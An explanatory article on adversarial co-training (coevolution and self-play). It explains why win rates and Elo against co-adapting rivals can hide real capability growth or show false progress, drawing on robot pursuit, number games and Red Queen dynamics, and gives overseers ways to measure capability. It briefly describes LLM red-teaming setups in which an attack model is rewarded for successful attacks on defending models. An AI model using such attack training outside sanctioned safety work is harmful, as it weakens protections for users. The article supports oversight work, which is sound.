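# How Adversarial Co-Training Can Hide Capability Growth, and How Overseers Can Measure It

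## What is adversarial co-training, and what does an overseer need to know about it?

Adversarial co-training means training two or more learners with opposed goals against each other. For example, one program chases while another flees, or one language model writes attacks while another tries to resist them. Both keep learning, whereas in ordinary training the learner faces a fixed test. Researchers in evolutionary computing, who improve programs through selection and random mutation, have worked on the idea since around 1990. They call it coevolution, a term from biology for species that evolve in response to each other. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to earn more reward, it is usually called self-play, and the learner plays against itself, its past versions or other agents training alongside it.

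In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace adversarial co-training from a 2014 method that pitted a generator of fake images against a detector, through robot control, simulated fighting and hide-and-seek, to word games between language models. They find that developers have most recently applied it widely to language-model safety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds debate and negotiation to these uses. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), one model generates hallucinations and another trains against it to detect them. Hallucinations are false statements that a language model presents as fact.

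Co-training makes capability hard to measure for an overseer, meaning any developer, auditor or regulator who must judge what the run is producing. The scores come from matches, and a match result depends on both players. Agents can become much more capable while their scores stay level. They can also win more and more without improving in any way an outsider would care about. In the first case, capability growth is "hidden" because the scores don't show it; the word doesn't imply that the agents intend to hide it.

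### One training loop, step by step

An experiment from 1998 is small enough to follow in full. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, evolved controllers for two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 centimetres across, working mainly in simulation. The predator had a simple camera. The prey had none but could drive twice as fast. A string of bits encoded the connection strengths of each robot's neural network, and the experimenters kept 100 such strings for each side. They ran the following loop for 100 generations:

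1. Each predator meets ten prey, the best one from each of the ten previous generations. Each prey meets ten predators chosen in the same way.
2. A chase ends when the predator touches the prey, or when time runs out after 500 motor updates. A catch gives the predator 1 point and the prey 0. An escape gives the prey 1 and the predator 0.
3. The points rank each population. The top 20 members produce five offspring each, which brings the population back to 100.
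4. Every bit in every offspring has a 2% chance of mutating, so a predator's 256 bits pick up about five changes. The new generation then starts again at step 1.

In this loop, the experimenters supplied only the outcome of each match for selection to act on. They never specified what a good chase looks like.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, write the general form for a population of attackers $P_A$ and a population of defenders $P_D$ at round $t$:

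$$P_A^{t+1} = U_A(P_A^t;\, P_D^t), \qquad P_D^{t+1} = U_D(P_D^t;\, P_A^t)$$

Here $U_A$ and $U_D$ are the update rules, which are steps 1 to 4 in the robot experiment. The difficulty comes entirely from the term after each semicolon, because it makes each side's update depend on the other side's current state. Freezing that term would give ordinary training against a fixed test.

Reinforcement learning follows the same loop but uses the scores differently. It keeps the same network and adjusts its parameters to make the actions that led to reward more likely, whereas an evolutionary algorithm discards low scorers and copies high scorers. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), for instance, the attack model earned reward for successful attacks, the defending models earned it for resisting them and finishing their original tasks, and both sides trained at once. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms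 Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) covers a scheme that combines the two approaches, in which each agent learns by reinforcement while the shared pool of agents serves as the population of an evolutionary algorithm.

Designers still have to decide who plays whom. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the whole family of methods as a population of policies (a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions) and a rule for sampling opponents from it. The simplest rule always picks the latest version, while another picks older versions at random. In *The Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon describe an evolutionary method called "Last Elite Opponent", which tests every member of one population against the other population's current champion. Designers also choose whether both sides learn at once or take turns, as in *Hallucination Self-Play*, where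 each role stays frozen while the other trains. An overseer needs to know these choices before reading any score from the run, because a 60% win rate against the latest opponent measures something different from a 60% win rate against a random past one.

### Absolute and relative scores

Suppose a robot solves a maze in 60 seconds one week and the same maze in 40 seconds the next. The maze did not change, so the robot has become better at it. The solving time is an absolute score. Now suppose a game-playing agent wins half its matches against a rival in both weeks, while the rival keeps learning. Both may have improved a great deal, or both may have become worse. The win rate is a relative score (coevolution papers also call it relative or instantaneous fitness), and its meaning changes as the rival changes. Cliff and Miller ran into this problem in 1995 with simulated pursuers and evaders.

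Some co-trained systems can be scored on an absolute scale. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) credits W. D. Hillis with the first use of coevolution in the field, in 1990. Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. The networks earned fitness for sorting test cases correctly, and the test cases earned it for making networks fail. Anyone could still judge a finished network outside the coevolution by checking that it sorts and counting its comparisons. Miconi (2007) points out in *The Road to Everywhere* that Hillis could have written an ordinary fitness function by hand, but used coevolution because it was more efficient.

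Sorting is the easy case because we can check whether the result is correct. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter on coevolutionary algorithms, starts from problems for which nobody has a function that evaluates solutions, and attributes the difficulty of judging progress to this lack. A chase has no test like the one for sorting, because we can't say how good a predator is without specifying the prey.

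### Payoff tables and intransitivity

A payoff table keeps track of who beats whom. Each row is a strategy for one player, each column a strategy for the other, and each cell holds the row player's result. For rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it looks like this:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

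Every row sums to zero, so no strategy is better than another on average. Paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper. This pattern, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, is called intransitivity. A learner that responds only to its latest rival can cycle through such strategies indefinitely and win after every switch. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization (2020)* demonstrates this in a simpler game, Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In this game, self-play against the latest agent oscillates without ever settling.

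A realistic game has too many strategies to list, so the rows and columns of the table have to come from the training run itself. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent from particular moments in training. Evolutionary work uses each generation's champion instead. Developers then play these saved agents against each other and fill in the cells with win rates. The ordinary training log covers only the small part of the table where the two opponents met during training. For example, an agent from late in the run may never have played a rival from early on.

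Intransitivity also undermines the most natural way to compare two agents, a direct match. Miconi imagines an individual A that defeats every opponent except Z, while Z defeats only A. A direct match would rank Z above A, which hardly anyone would accept. Miconi concludes that a claim of superiority needs a common set of opponents and a criterion for combining the results against them.

### Local, historical and global progress

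Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress by the set of opponents against which newer agents do better than their ancestors. Progress is local if they do better against the current opponents, historical if they do better against all opponents so far in the run, and global if they do better against all possible opponents.

The three can disagree about the same pair of agents. Imagine a chasing game with ten possible prey. Four have appeared in the training run, and prey 4 is the current opponent. An early predator catches prey 1 and 2. A late predator catches prey 3 and 4 but can no longer catch prey 1 and 2. The early predator would catch four of the six prey that never appeared in the run, and the late predator would catch one.

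| Prey used for the comparison | Early predator catches | Late predator catches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prey | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Local progress |
| All prey met so far | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | No historical progress |
| All possible prey | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Global decline |

The training score reflects only the top row and looks excellent. The score can also underrate an agent. Miconi warns that a run may discard an agent that does worse against past opponents but would have done better against the full set.

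The criterion in this table is the number of prey caught. A stricter criterion, Pareto dominance, ranks one agent above another only if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The two predators in the middle row have equal counts, but neither dominates the other because each catches two prey that the other misses. An overseer who hears that a run "made progress" therefore has to ask which criterion was used, as well as which opponents.

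Selection produces local progress directly because it acts only on results against current opponents. Historical or global progress needs a further cause. According to Miconi, much early work on coevolution assumed that local progress adds up to historical progress and that historical progress amounts to global progress, but neither assumption holds in general. An overseer can measure local progress from the run itself and historical progress from saved checkpoints. Global progress can't be computed exactly in any game of realistic size, so people estimate it with a sample of opponents that had no part in the training. Even an exact figure would need careful interpretation. Most of the possible neural networks for a prey robot probably make hopeless prey, so an average over all of them would be a poor measure of performance against the few that are hard to catch.

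### How arms races end

Researchers in this area often hope to produce an arms race, a process that biologists described first. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs explain that an adaptation in one lineage, such as predators, changes the selection pressure on another, such as their prey, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this keeps happening in both directions, escalation may follow. In a passage that Miconi quotes, they note that modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than Eocene predators, some 40 million years ago, were at catching theirs. Yet modern predators might massacre Eocene prey. In that case, the success rate would have stayed flat while both sides improved enormously.

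An arms race need not keep escalating, and it can go four ways. One lineage may drive the other to extinction. One may reach its optimum and prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a mutual local optimum, as Dawkins and Krebs suggest flowers and bees have done. Or the race may cycle continuously, the last of the four outcomes they consider.

Later fieldwork has found several of these patterns, sometimes in a single pair of species. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* examines poisonous newts and the snakes that eat them. In some places, the two species appear to be still escalating. In others, the snakes rapidly evolved such extreme resistance that the newts' toxicity no longer exerts any pressure on them, and the newts have stopped responding. For bacteria and the viruses that infect them, *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*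 distinguishes arms races, in which resistance and infectivity keep broadening, from fluctuating selection (Red Queen dynamics).

The analogy with training is imperfect because a training run refills its populations by design, so a hopelessly beaten side does not die out. It stays and loses every match, and its scores no longer distinguish its better members from its worse ones. Researchers call this disengagement, and Miconi and Channon treat it as the computer's version of extinction. Disengagement shows up as a lopsided score, but the remaining outcomes are harder to tell apart, because a win rate near one half fits continued escalation, a mutual standstill and some kinds of cycle equally well.

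### Three questions an overseer may ask

Asking whether a co-training run is making progress is too vague, because an overseer may want to know whether the agents are still learning, what they are learning, or how capable they would be in other settings. These questions require different evidence, and the answer to one may suggest progress when the answer to another does not.

To tell whether the agents in a run are still learning, someone has to compare agents from different points in training against the same opponents. The relative score does not provide this comparison. A developer deciding whether to keep paying for computing time may need only this comparison.

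An overseer has to watch how the agents behave to find out what they are learning, because the win rate doesn't show it. A predator that catches 80% of its prey might be chasing them well, or it might be waiting in a corner that the current prey happen to favour.

Auditors and regulators often most want to know how capable the agents would be elsewhere, which is the hardest thing to measure from inside the run. *IB-RL (2026)*, which trains two dialogue agents with misaligned objectives against each other, treats evaluating the resulting policy outside its training interaction as a separate problem. Agents can keep learning without becoming more capable elsewhere if they learn only to exploit a quirk of their current rival. They can also stop learning at a level that would be formidable against anyone else. Even global progress in Miconi's sense covers only opponents within the same game,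 so a predator that could catch every possible prey in a 47-centimetre arena might still catch none in a corridor.

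## Why can a flat or falling score hide real improvement?

When two opponents improve at the same pace, their match results stay the same. Coevolution researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the metaphor to science in a 1973 paper about extinction.

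### From fossils to training scores

Van Valen looked at how long the members of a group, such as mammal genera, lasted in the fossil record. If a group loses a constant share of its members in every million years, then out of $N_0$ original members the number that last at least $t$ million years is

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{-\delta t}$$

where $\delta$ is the extinction rate. With a logarithmic vertical axis, this curve becomes a straight line. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* reproduces Van Valen's plots for extinct mammal genera and for extinct families of brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals, and both are close to straight. So a genus that had already survived for 50 million years was apparently no safer than one that had just appeared.

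This is odd, because if adaptations accumulate, an old lineage should be harder to kill off than a young one. Van Valen's explanation was that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which also adapt. In Cartlidge and Bullock's retelling (*Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, 2004), these counter-adaptations continually wear away any advantage a species gains. As a result, evolution continues while average relative fitness stays constant, according to Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (*Running with the Red Queen*, 2014).

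Heylighen (1993), in *The Red Queen Principle*, gives the example of a forest where trees compete for light by growing taller. Eventually all of them are taller, but each gets about as much sunlight as before. Someone who recorded only the light reaching each tree, and not its height, would miss the growth.

Biologists still argue about how much of nature works this way. Brockhurst and colleagues note that critics have questioned the fossil evidence for constant extinction. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled three interacting species and found that all three kept adapting in a very small minority of outcomes. These objections don't affect the computational version, which depends only on how researchers define the score, but they are a reason not to assume that every flat curve hides an arms race.

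Both sides can also keep changing without steadily improving on any single scale. Brockhurst and colleagues explain that in fluctuating selection, parasites track whichever host type is common, so rare types gain the advantage. They also describe a chase, in which the victim keeps evolving in new directions and its exploiter follows.

### Why an exact copy always scores 50%

Self-play against the latest version is the extreme case. Take any symmetric game, meaning one in which both players have the same options and neither role has an advantage. Count a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, so that the two players' scores always add up to 1. Let $p$ be an agent's expected score against an exact copy of itself. The copy's expected score is then $1-p$. But the two players are identical, so they must expect the same score:

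$$p = 1 - p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This derivation doesn't depend on skill, so a beginner and a world champion both average 50% against copies of themselves. The diagonal entries of the rock-paper-scissors table are zero for the same reason.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) trained agents by self-play for 70,000 updates, then played the final version against checkpoints saved along the way, with 1,000 games per pairing in each of three training runs. In the game G1Boxing, the final agent won more than 80% of its games against every earlier checkpoint. The paper interprets the wide margins over even recent checkpoints as a sign that training had not yet levelled off.

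Pursuit games are not symmetric, so a 50% catch rate does not necessarily mean the two sides are equally skilled. If the prey can drive twice as fast as the predator, the catch rate might stay at 20% while both sides improve evenly. The catch rate depends on how much the rules favour one role as well as on the players' skill.

Some scoring rules also guarantee a constant average among many players. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve small programs called warriors, which fight for control of a simulated computer in the 1984 game Core War. A battle among $N$ warriors distributes $N$ units of fitness in total, and the warriors still running at each time step split that step's portion equally. As long as at least one warrior survives, the average is exactly one unit per warrior, however good the warriors are, and one can gain only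 at the expense of others. To find out whether the warriors were improving, Kumar and colleagues tested them against 317 warriors written by people. Across 96 independent runs, the average fraction of these that the evolved warriors defeated or tied rose as the rounds went on.

### An example with Elo ratings

Developers of game-playing agents know about this problem. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a documentation page from a company that makes game-development software, warns that reward may not track learning in adversarial games and recommends Elo ratings instead. Elo is a method from chess that gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

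$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose two rivals both start at 1500. The difference is zero, so each expects to score 50%. After a long period of training, each has gained 400 points and stands at 1900. The difference is still zero, and each still expects 50%. Now let either of them play the other's starting version. The difference is 400 points, and the formula gives

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-1}} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

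Both rivals were once evenly matched with the same old opponent, and now each wins about ten of every eleven points against it. Their results against each other don't show this improvement, because any gain that both players share cancels out of $R_B - R_A$.

The example takes the 400-point gains as known, but a developer who watched only the two rivals' games against each other could not have discovered them. After each game, the standard Elo update moves points from one player to the other. With a typical step size, the winner of an even game gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. If the rivals played only each other, their ratings would still add up to 3000 however much both improved. The ratings can show a shared gain only if the developer also includes unchanging opponents, such as the saved starting versions, and holds their ratings fixed. Unity tells users to expect a steadily increasing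 rating if training works correctly, but that advice makes sense only when the pool includes such fixed-rating opponents.

Even so, a rating that accounts for the opposition is usually better than a simple total. Funes (2001), in *From the Red Queen Effect to Statistical Fitness*, describes learning this from agents that played the video game Tron against human visitors. An agent earned points for doing better than average against each person it played, so older agents that had played hundreds of people built up large totals. A newcomer could win every game and still rank below a veteran that was only slightly better than average. Funes later got better rankings from paired comparisons, the family of statistical methods that includes Elo.

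### Cliff and Miller's 700 generations

The Elo example is invented, but Cliff and Miller reported the same pattern from an actual run in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995). They evolved a population of 100 pursuers against a population of 100 evaders for 700 generations, with neural networks controlling both sides. Each individual's score came from contests with the best opponent of the previous generation, an arrangement Miconi and Channon call "Last Elite Opponent". A pursuer in generation 400 therefore faced an evader produced by about 400 generations of selection, and its score did not measure how well it would do against the evaders of generation 1.

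The pursuers' mean score peaked in generation 205 of 700. The evaders' mean score fell for about 300 generations and then stayed near 70% of its starting level. Anyone who read these as ordinary training curves would have concluded that the pursuers stopped improving after generation 205 and that the evaders ended up worse than they started.

Cliff and Miller then tested the final champions against champions saved from earlier generations, a comparison now called a CIAO plot. The final champions generally did better against older opponents than against recent ones. The main gains came between about generations 200 and 350. The curves looked least promising at almost exactly that time, because the pursuers' mean had just passed its peak and the evaders' mean kept falling until about generation 300.

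The curves follow the average member of each population, while the later tests used only champions. An average can fall while the champion improves, for example because most random mutations damage a finely tuned controller. The Red Queen effect may therefore explain only part of the gap between the curves and the tests. Either way, the champions had improved in ways the curves did not show.

Such a test is possible only because a simulation can restore opponents from earlier generations. Cartlidge and Bullock point out that in nature it would take cloning or time travel to match a modern predator against its prey's ancestors. Developers face the same difficulty when the opponents are people. Funes could not rerun the Tron agents against the human players of two years earlier, because nobody could recreate how those people had played then.

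### What a curve can and cannot rule out

The same curve of relative scores could have come from quite different changes in the two populations, a problem Cliff and Miller called "fitness ambiguities". The table below gives examples using Elo ratings. A and B start at the same rating, so A's score begins at 50%. The last column shows A's expected score against B as B was at the start, which an overseer would want but does not have.

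| A's score against current B | What may have happened | A's score against starting B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at 50% | Both gain 400 points | 91% |
| Flat at 50% | Neither changes | 50% |
| Flat at 50% | Both lose 400 points | 9% |
| Falls to 36% | A gains 400, B gains 500 | 91% |
| Falls to 36% | A loses 100, B does not change | 36% |
| Rises to 76% | A gains 200, B does not change | 76% |
| Rises to 76% | A loses 100, B loses 300 | 36% |

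A player's score can therefore fall even when the player improves greatly, as long as its opponent improves more, and it can rise when the player gets worse. The problem is larger than the table shows. Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent intransitive strategies, and two populations that cycle through such strategies may also produce a flat curve. Populations that drift, meaning they change at random, may produce one too.

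Cartlidge and Bullock conclude that plots of relative fitness over time are "effectively meaningless", because an observer can't use them to tell progress from cycling or drift. That seems a little too strong. If a score moves by more than chance would explain, at least one side has changed, and a score near 0% or 100% is a sign of disengagement. Within a single generation, the scores also rank individuals that faced the same opponents. But Cartlidge and Bullock are right that an observer can't tell from the curve alone whether today's agents are better than last month's.

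The same ambiguity affects language models. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a proposer sets tasks and a solver tries to complete them. When the researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained only the solver, the solver's success rate quickly rose to nearly 90% and levelled off, because it had mastered the tasks that this proposer could set. When they trained both, the solver's success rate dipped. They call the dip "not a sign of performance degradation" and attribute it to the proposer learning to write harder tasks. A weaker solver would also have produced a dip, so the curve alone can't show which explanation is right. But joint training gave the highest average score in their evaluation, well above training the solver alone, which is better evidence that the solver had improved. Someone choosing between the two runs by in-game success would probably have picked the weaker solver.

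Cliff and Miller were concerned that a researcher who sees flat or falling scores cannot tell whether the run is failing or making hidden progress, and so does not know whether to stop it. In their experiment, someone who gave up on the pursuers soon after generation 205 would have missed most of the main gains. Someone who noticed those gains and kept going out of faith in the method would have run another 350 generations after the main gains were over. The training curves gave no good reason to stop at either point. For an auditor or regulator, the more serious mistake may be to take a level score as evidence that capability has levelled off and therefore delay testing the agents.

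### Progress against whom?

Cliff and Miller's later matches showed progress against earlier opponents from the same run. Miconi calls this historical progress, and it doesn't establish whether there was also global progress. Simione and Nolfi (2019) reviewed the competitive experiments published up to then and found no evidence of long-term global progress. They cite Cliff and Miller's 1996 work as an example of cycling. A pursuer from generation 700 that reliably outruns the evaders of generation 100 has learned to beat evaders descended from one starting population. It might do no better than its ancestors against an evader from a second run with a different starting population.

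## When does winning more not mean getting better?

A learner can beat its predecessor at every step of training and still finish where it started. This can happen in rock-paper-scissors, where it does no harm because all the moves are equally good. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) introduces very simple games, called number games, in which players do differ in ability.

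### A game played with two numbers

In the simplest version, each player is a single number and the higher number wins. An observer can see every player's true ability, but the learning algorithm receives only wins and losses. The intransitive version gives each player two numbers, and the rule compares two players only on the number where they are closer. A player who is higher on both numbers always wins, so there is still an obvious way to improve.

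Take three players, $a = (1, 6)$, $b = (4, 5)$ and $c = (2, 4)$. Players $a$ and $b$ differ by 3 on the first number and by 1 on the second, so the second decides, and $a$ wins by 6 to 5. By the same rule $b$ beats $c$, and $c$ beats $a$. Now suppose that a population consists of copies of $a$, and that any mutant able to beat the current champion takes over:

| Champion | How it beat the previous champion | Sum of its two numbers |
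|---|---|---|
| $a = (1, 6)$ | (start) | 7 |
| $c = (2, 4)$ | 2 to 1 on the first number | 6 |
| $b = (4, 5)$ | 5 to 4 on the second number | 9 |
| $a = (1, 6)$ | 6 to 5 on the second number | 7 |

Every new champion won its match, so a training log would record three improvements in a row. Watson and Pollack say such a population "chases its own tail".

Two of the three wins made the population worse, for a reason that applies generally. The player ahead on the number with the smaller difference wins the match. If that player is behind on the other number, it must be behind by more than it leads, so its sum is lower than the loser's. A win is therefore real progress only when the winner leads on both numbers.

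Even so, a learner in this game can still improve. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals studied a hill-climber, an algorithm that keeps one player, mutates it at random and adopts the mutant whenever the mutant wins. They proved that it moves in the direction of the average winning mutation. If mutations are equally likely anywhere within a distance of 1, half of the winning ones raise both numbers and add about 0.85 to the sum on average, while the other half subtract about 0.35. The net gain is about 0.25 per win, compared with 0.60 in a game that only compares sums. Intransitivity therefore slows this learner by more than half but doesn't stop it.

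Other rules do stop the hill-climber from improving. If the winning mutations balance out exactly, it wanders at random, although Funes and Pujals point out that this happens only in a perfectly balanced game. They also construct a "deceiving" game, in which the average winning mutation leads towards players that lose to the starting player. Each new player beats its parent, but as the winning streak grows, the chance of losing to an early ancestor approaches 100%.

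A ceiling on ability can also make wins less likely to reflect improvement. Noble's lecture slides on Watson and Pollack's work, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe a version with ten numbers, each capped at 10, where the number on which two players are closest again decides the winner. Selection in this version can push true ability down, and Noble stresses that random drift is not the cause. The cap may be part of the explanation. A player near the top has little room to raise every number at once, so a larger share of its available wins lower its true ability. Funes and Pujals similarly found that in a bounded space the hill-climber never settles on the best players, even when they exist.

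### Learners that follow gradients

Most modern systems adjust their parameters along a gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the score fastest. They can cycle too, and the smallest example has two parameters. One player adjusts $x$ to lower $f(x, y) = xy$, and the other adjusts $y$ to raise it. Matching Pennies has this form. If the players choose heads with probabilities $\tfrac{1}{2} + x$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} + y$, the expected payoff to the player who wants the coins to match is $4xy$.

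The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone, at $x = y = 0$. The slope of $f$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so if both players take a step of size $r$ at the same time, they move to

$$x' = x - r\,y, \qquad y' = y + r\,x$$

Each step is sensible on its own. Against the opponent as it stood a moment ago, the first player's step improves its result by $ry^2$ and the second player's improves its result by $rx^2$. But squaring the new values and adding them gives

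$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (x^2 - 2rxy + r^2y^2) + (y^2 + 2rxy + r^2x^2) = (1 + r^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

The middle terms cancel, so the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $1 + r^2$ at every step. With $r = 0.1$, the distance after 100 steps is $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ times its starting value. The players circle the equilibrium and drift outwards because each corrects for a position the other has already left. If they take turns updating instead, they stop drifting outwards but keep circling.

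The average of their play behaves much better. Every step adds $r$ times the current $x$ to $y$, so after $T$ steps the total change in $y$ is $r$ times the sum of all the $x$ values. Rearranging gives

$$\text{average of } x = \frac{y_T - y_0}{r\,T}$$

and the average of $y$ follows in the same way. As long as the players stay within a limited range, the top of the fraction stays limited while the bottom keeps growing, so the average approaches zero. Intuitively, the time spent on one side of the equilibrium cancels the time spent on the other.

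Suppose the players start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$. After 100 steps with $r = 0.1$, they are 1.64 away from equilibrium, but their average position is only 0.26 away. The average stays close to equilibrium only if the steps are small enough. After 1,000 steps with $r = 0.1$, the players are about 145 away and their average is 1.4 away. With $r = 0.01$ and 10,000 steps, the players end up 1.65 away and their average is within 0.03 of equilibrium.

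In Matching Pennies, playing the average means picking a saved checkpoint at random before each game. A developer who does this may have a nearly unbeatable player, even though the latest checkpoint alone has a strong, exploitable preference for heads or tails. An overseer who tests only the latest checkpoint could therefore underestimate what the run has produced.

Whether a learner circles also depends on its update rule. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) ran several learners on rock-paper-scissors and measured how far their final mix of moves was from equilibrium, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A plain evolution strategy ended slightly further away than it began, at about 0.09. A gradient method with a correction for the opponent's movement went from about 0.08 to almost zero. In a 100-strategy version of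 the game, even the corrected method made no measurable progress. Shi and colleagues also warn that a strong strategy may look weak if it is tested at a bad point in the cycle.

### Forgetting and over-specialising

Cycles can also arise without intransitivity. *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge's 2004 doctoral thesis on coevolution, retells an example from Dawkins and Krebs in which larger always beats smaller. Predators grow large enough to swallow their prey, and prey grow too large to swallow. Size is a burden, and eventually one side can no longer sustain it. Once that side shrinks, the other no longer benefits from its bulk, so it may shrink as well, and the race can start again.

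Cycles can also begin when a learner forgets an ability it once had. If all the prey that hid in corners have disappeared, a predator that can no longer search corners is at no disadvantage, and mutations or further training can erase the skill. Prey that hide in corners would then do well again. Cartlidge describes this loss of earlier adaptations as one way into a cycle, but forgetting and cycling are distinct problems. A learner can lose a skill and never regain it, and the players in the numbers game above cycle without any skill decaying from disuse, because selection itself favours each step backwards.

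A population can forget even a perfect strategy while opponents are still testing it. In *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Benford and Lehre (2025) studied when two evolving populations will keep an equilibrium after finding it. They call an algorithm stable if the equilibrium strategies hold their share of the populations for a time that grows exponentially with population size. They proved that stability depends on a threshold in the mutation rate. For example, if selection can at most double the share of the good strategies in each generation, and mutation leaves fewer than half of the copies intact, that share must shrink, however good the strategies are. But with too little mutation, the populations may never find the equilibrium.

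Over-specialisation is a different failure, in which a learner keeps improving but on too few things. Noble also describes Watson and Pollack's version of the game for this failure, in which players again have ten numbers but the number on which they differ most decides the match. A generalist with 5 on every number would lose to a specialist with 9 on one number and 2 on the other nine, because they differ by 4 on the specialist's best number and by only 3 on the rest. The specialist wins even though its numbers add up to 27 and the generalist's to 50. Populations under this rule concentrate on a few numbers at a time, and no true generalists evolve. Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players who discover that their rivals react slowly. They hit harder and harder while their agility, accuracy and stamina decline, and an all-round player could then beat them.

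These failures affect the current agent's abilities differently. After a full cycle, the agent is about as capable as one cycle ago and may be weaker than a checkpoint saved in between, as $a$ is weaker than $b$. After forgetting, it has lost an ability, though an earlier checkpoint may still have that ability. An over-specialised agent may be more capable at one thing than any of its ancestors. An auditor who tests the tennis players on a broad set of skills would give them a poor average and could miss an exceptional serve.

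In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack also treat cycling and forgetting as separate failures. They argue that records of each generation's champion are not enough to detect the common failures, because a champion reveals little about the rest of its population. A skill might survive in the champion after most of the population has lost it, or disappear from the champion while most of the population still has it.

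### How common are cycles?

Toy games show that cycles are possible, but they are designed to cycle. Biologists have found some cycles in nature. Cartlidge recounts fieldwork on side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types. Aggressive orange-throated males overpower blue-throated males, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated males to mate. The proportions of the three types oscillated over six years.

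Such cases seem to be the exception. In *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, Cebra and Strang (2022) state that most real competitive systems are predominantly transitive, and they attribute this to similarity among competitors. If results depend smoothly on traits such as speed and strength, the dependence is close to linear among players with nearly the same traits. Results then depend on a single weighted sum of the traits, and players ranked by a single sum cannot form a cycle. This argument does not apply to the numbers game, because its rule is not smooth. Dividing all the numbers in the example by a thousand would make the players almost identical, but they would still beat each other in a circle. The argument also fails near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, where the linear part is zero and only the cyclic part remains.

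If Cebra and Strang are right, an overseer should expect few cycles among neighbouring checkpoints, which are usually similar, and more among checkpoints from distant parts of a run. A yeast experiment fits this pattern: Buskirk, Rokes and Lang found that yeast from generation 1,000 outcompeted a recent ancestor but lost to a distant one. Comparing each generation only with the one before it would have missed the decline.

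*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share a common shape. If all the strategies for a game are arranged by height, with the strongest at the top, the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. There are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many ways to be mediocre, so the shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top.

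To measure this shape, Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into levels by a procedure they call Nash clustering:

1. Let every strategy play every other, and record the results in a payoff table.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of the table, which is usually a mixture of several strategies. The strategies in the mixture form the top level.
3. Remove them, find the equilibrium of what remains, and repeat until no strategies are left.

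The order of the levels represents skill, and the number of strategies in a level represents the amount of cycling there. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, the top level would contain rock, paper and scissors, and the second would contain only the losing move. In a game without cycles or draws, every level would contain a single strategy.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that long cycles must exist in many games. Players can use their early moves as a code to announce their strategies, then look up the agreed result for that pair of strategies in a table and play to produce it. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. In noughts and crosses, this code can support any pattern among 47 strategies, and Go has cycles at least $2^{1000}$ strategies long. No sensible person would play this way, so the proof is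 little help in predicting which cycles training would encounter.

The evidence on that question comes from experiments with nine real games. For most of them, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents per game with standard search programs, varying how far the programs looked ahead and including some that tried to lose. The levels were widest at middling skill and narrowed towards both ends, though in Go on a 3×3 board, even the top level contained more than one strategy. Some games designed for theorists did not fit this pattern. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the levels kept widening with skill, because strong play requires being unpredictable in more and more ways.

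To test how this shape affects training, Czarnecki and colleagues started with populations of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all of the real games, but populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every case. A learner that trains against too few opponents can therefore get stuck in a cycle even when the game has clear levels of skill. The risk should be greatest at intermediate skill levels, where an overseer can also learn the least from a winning streak.

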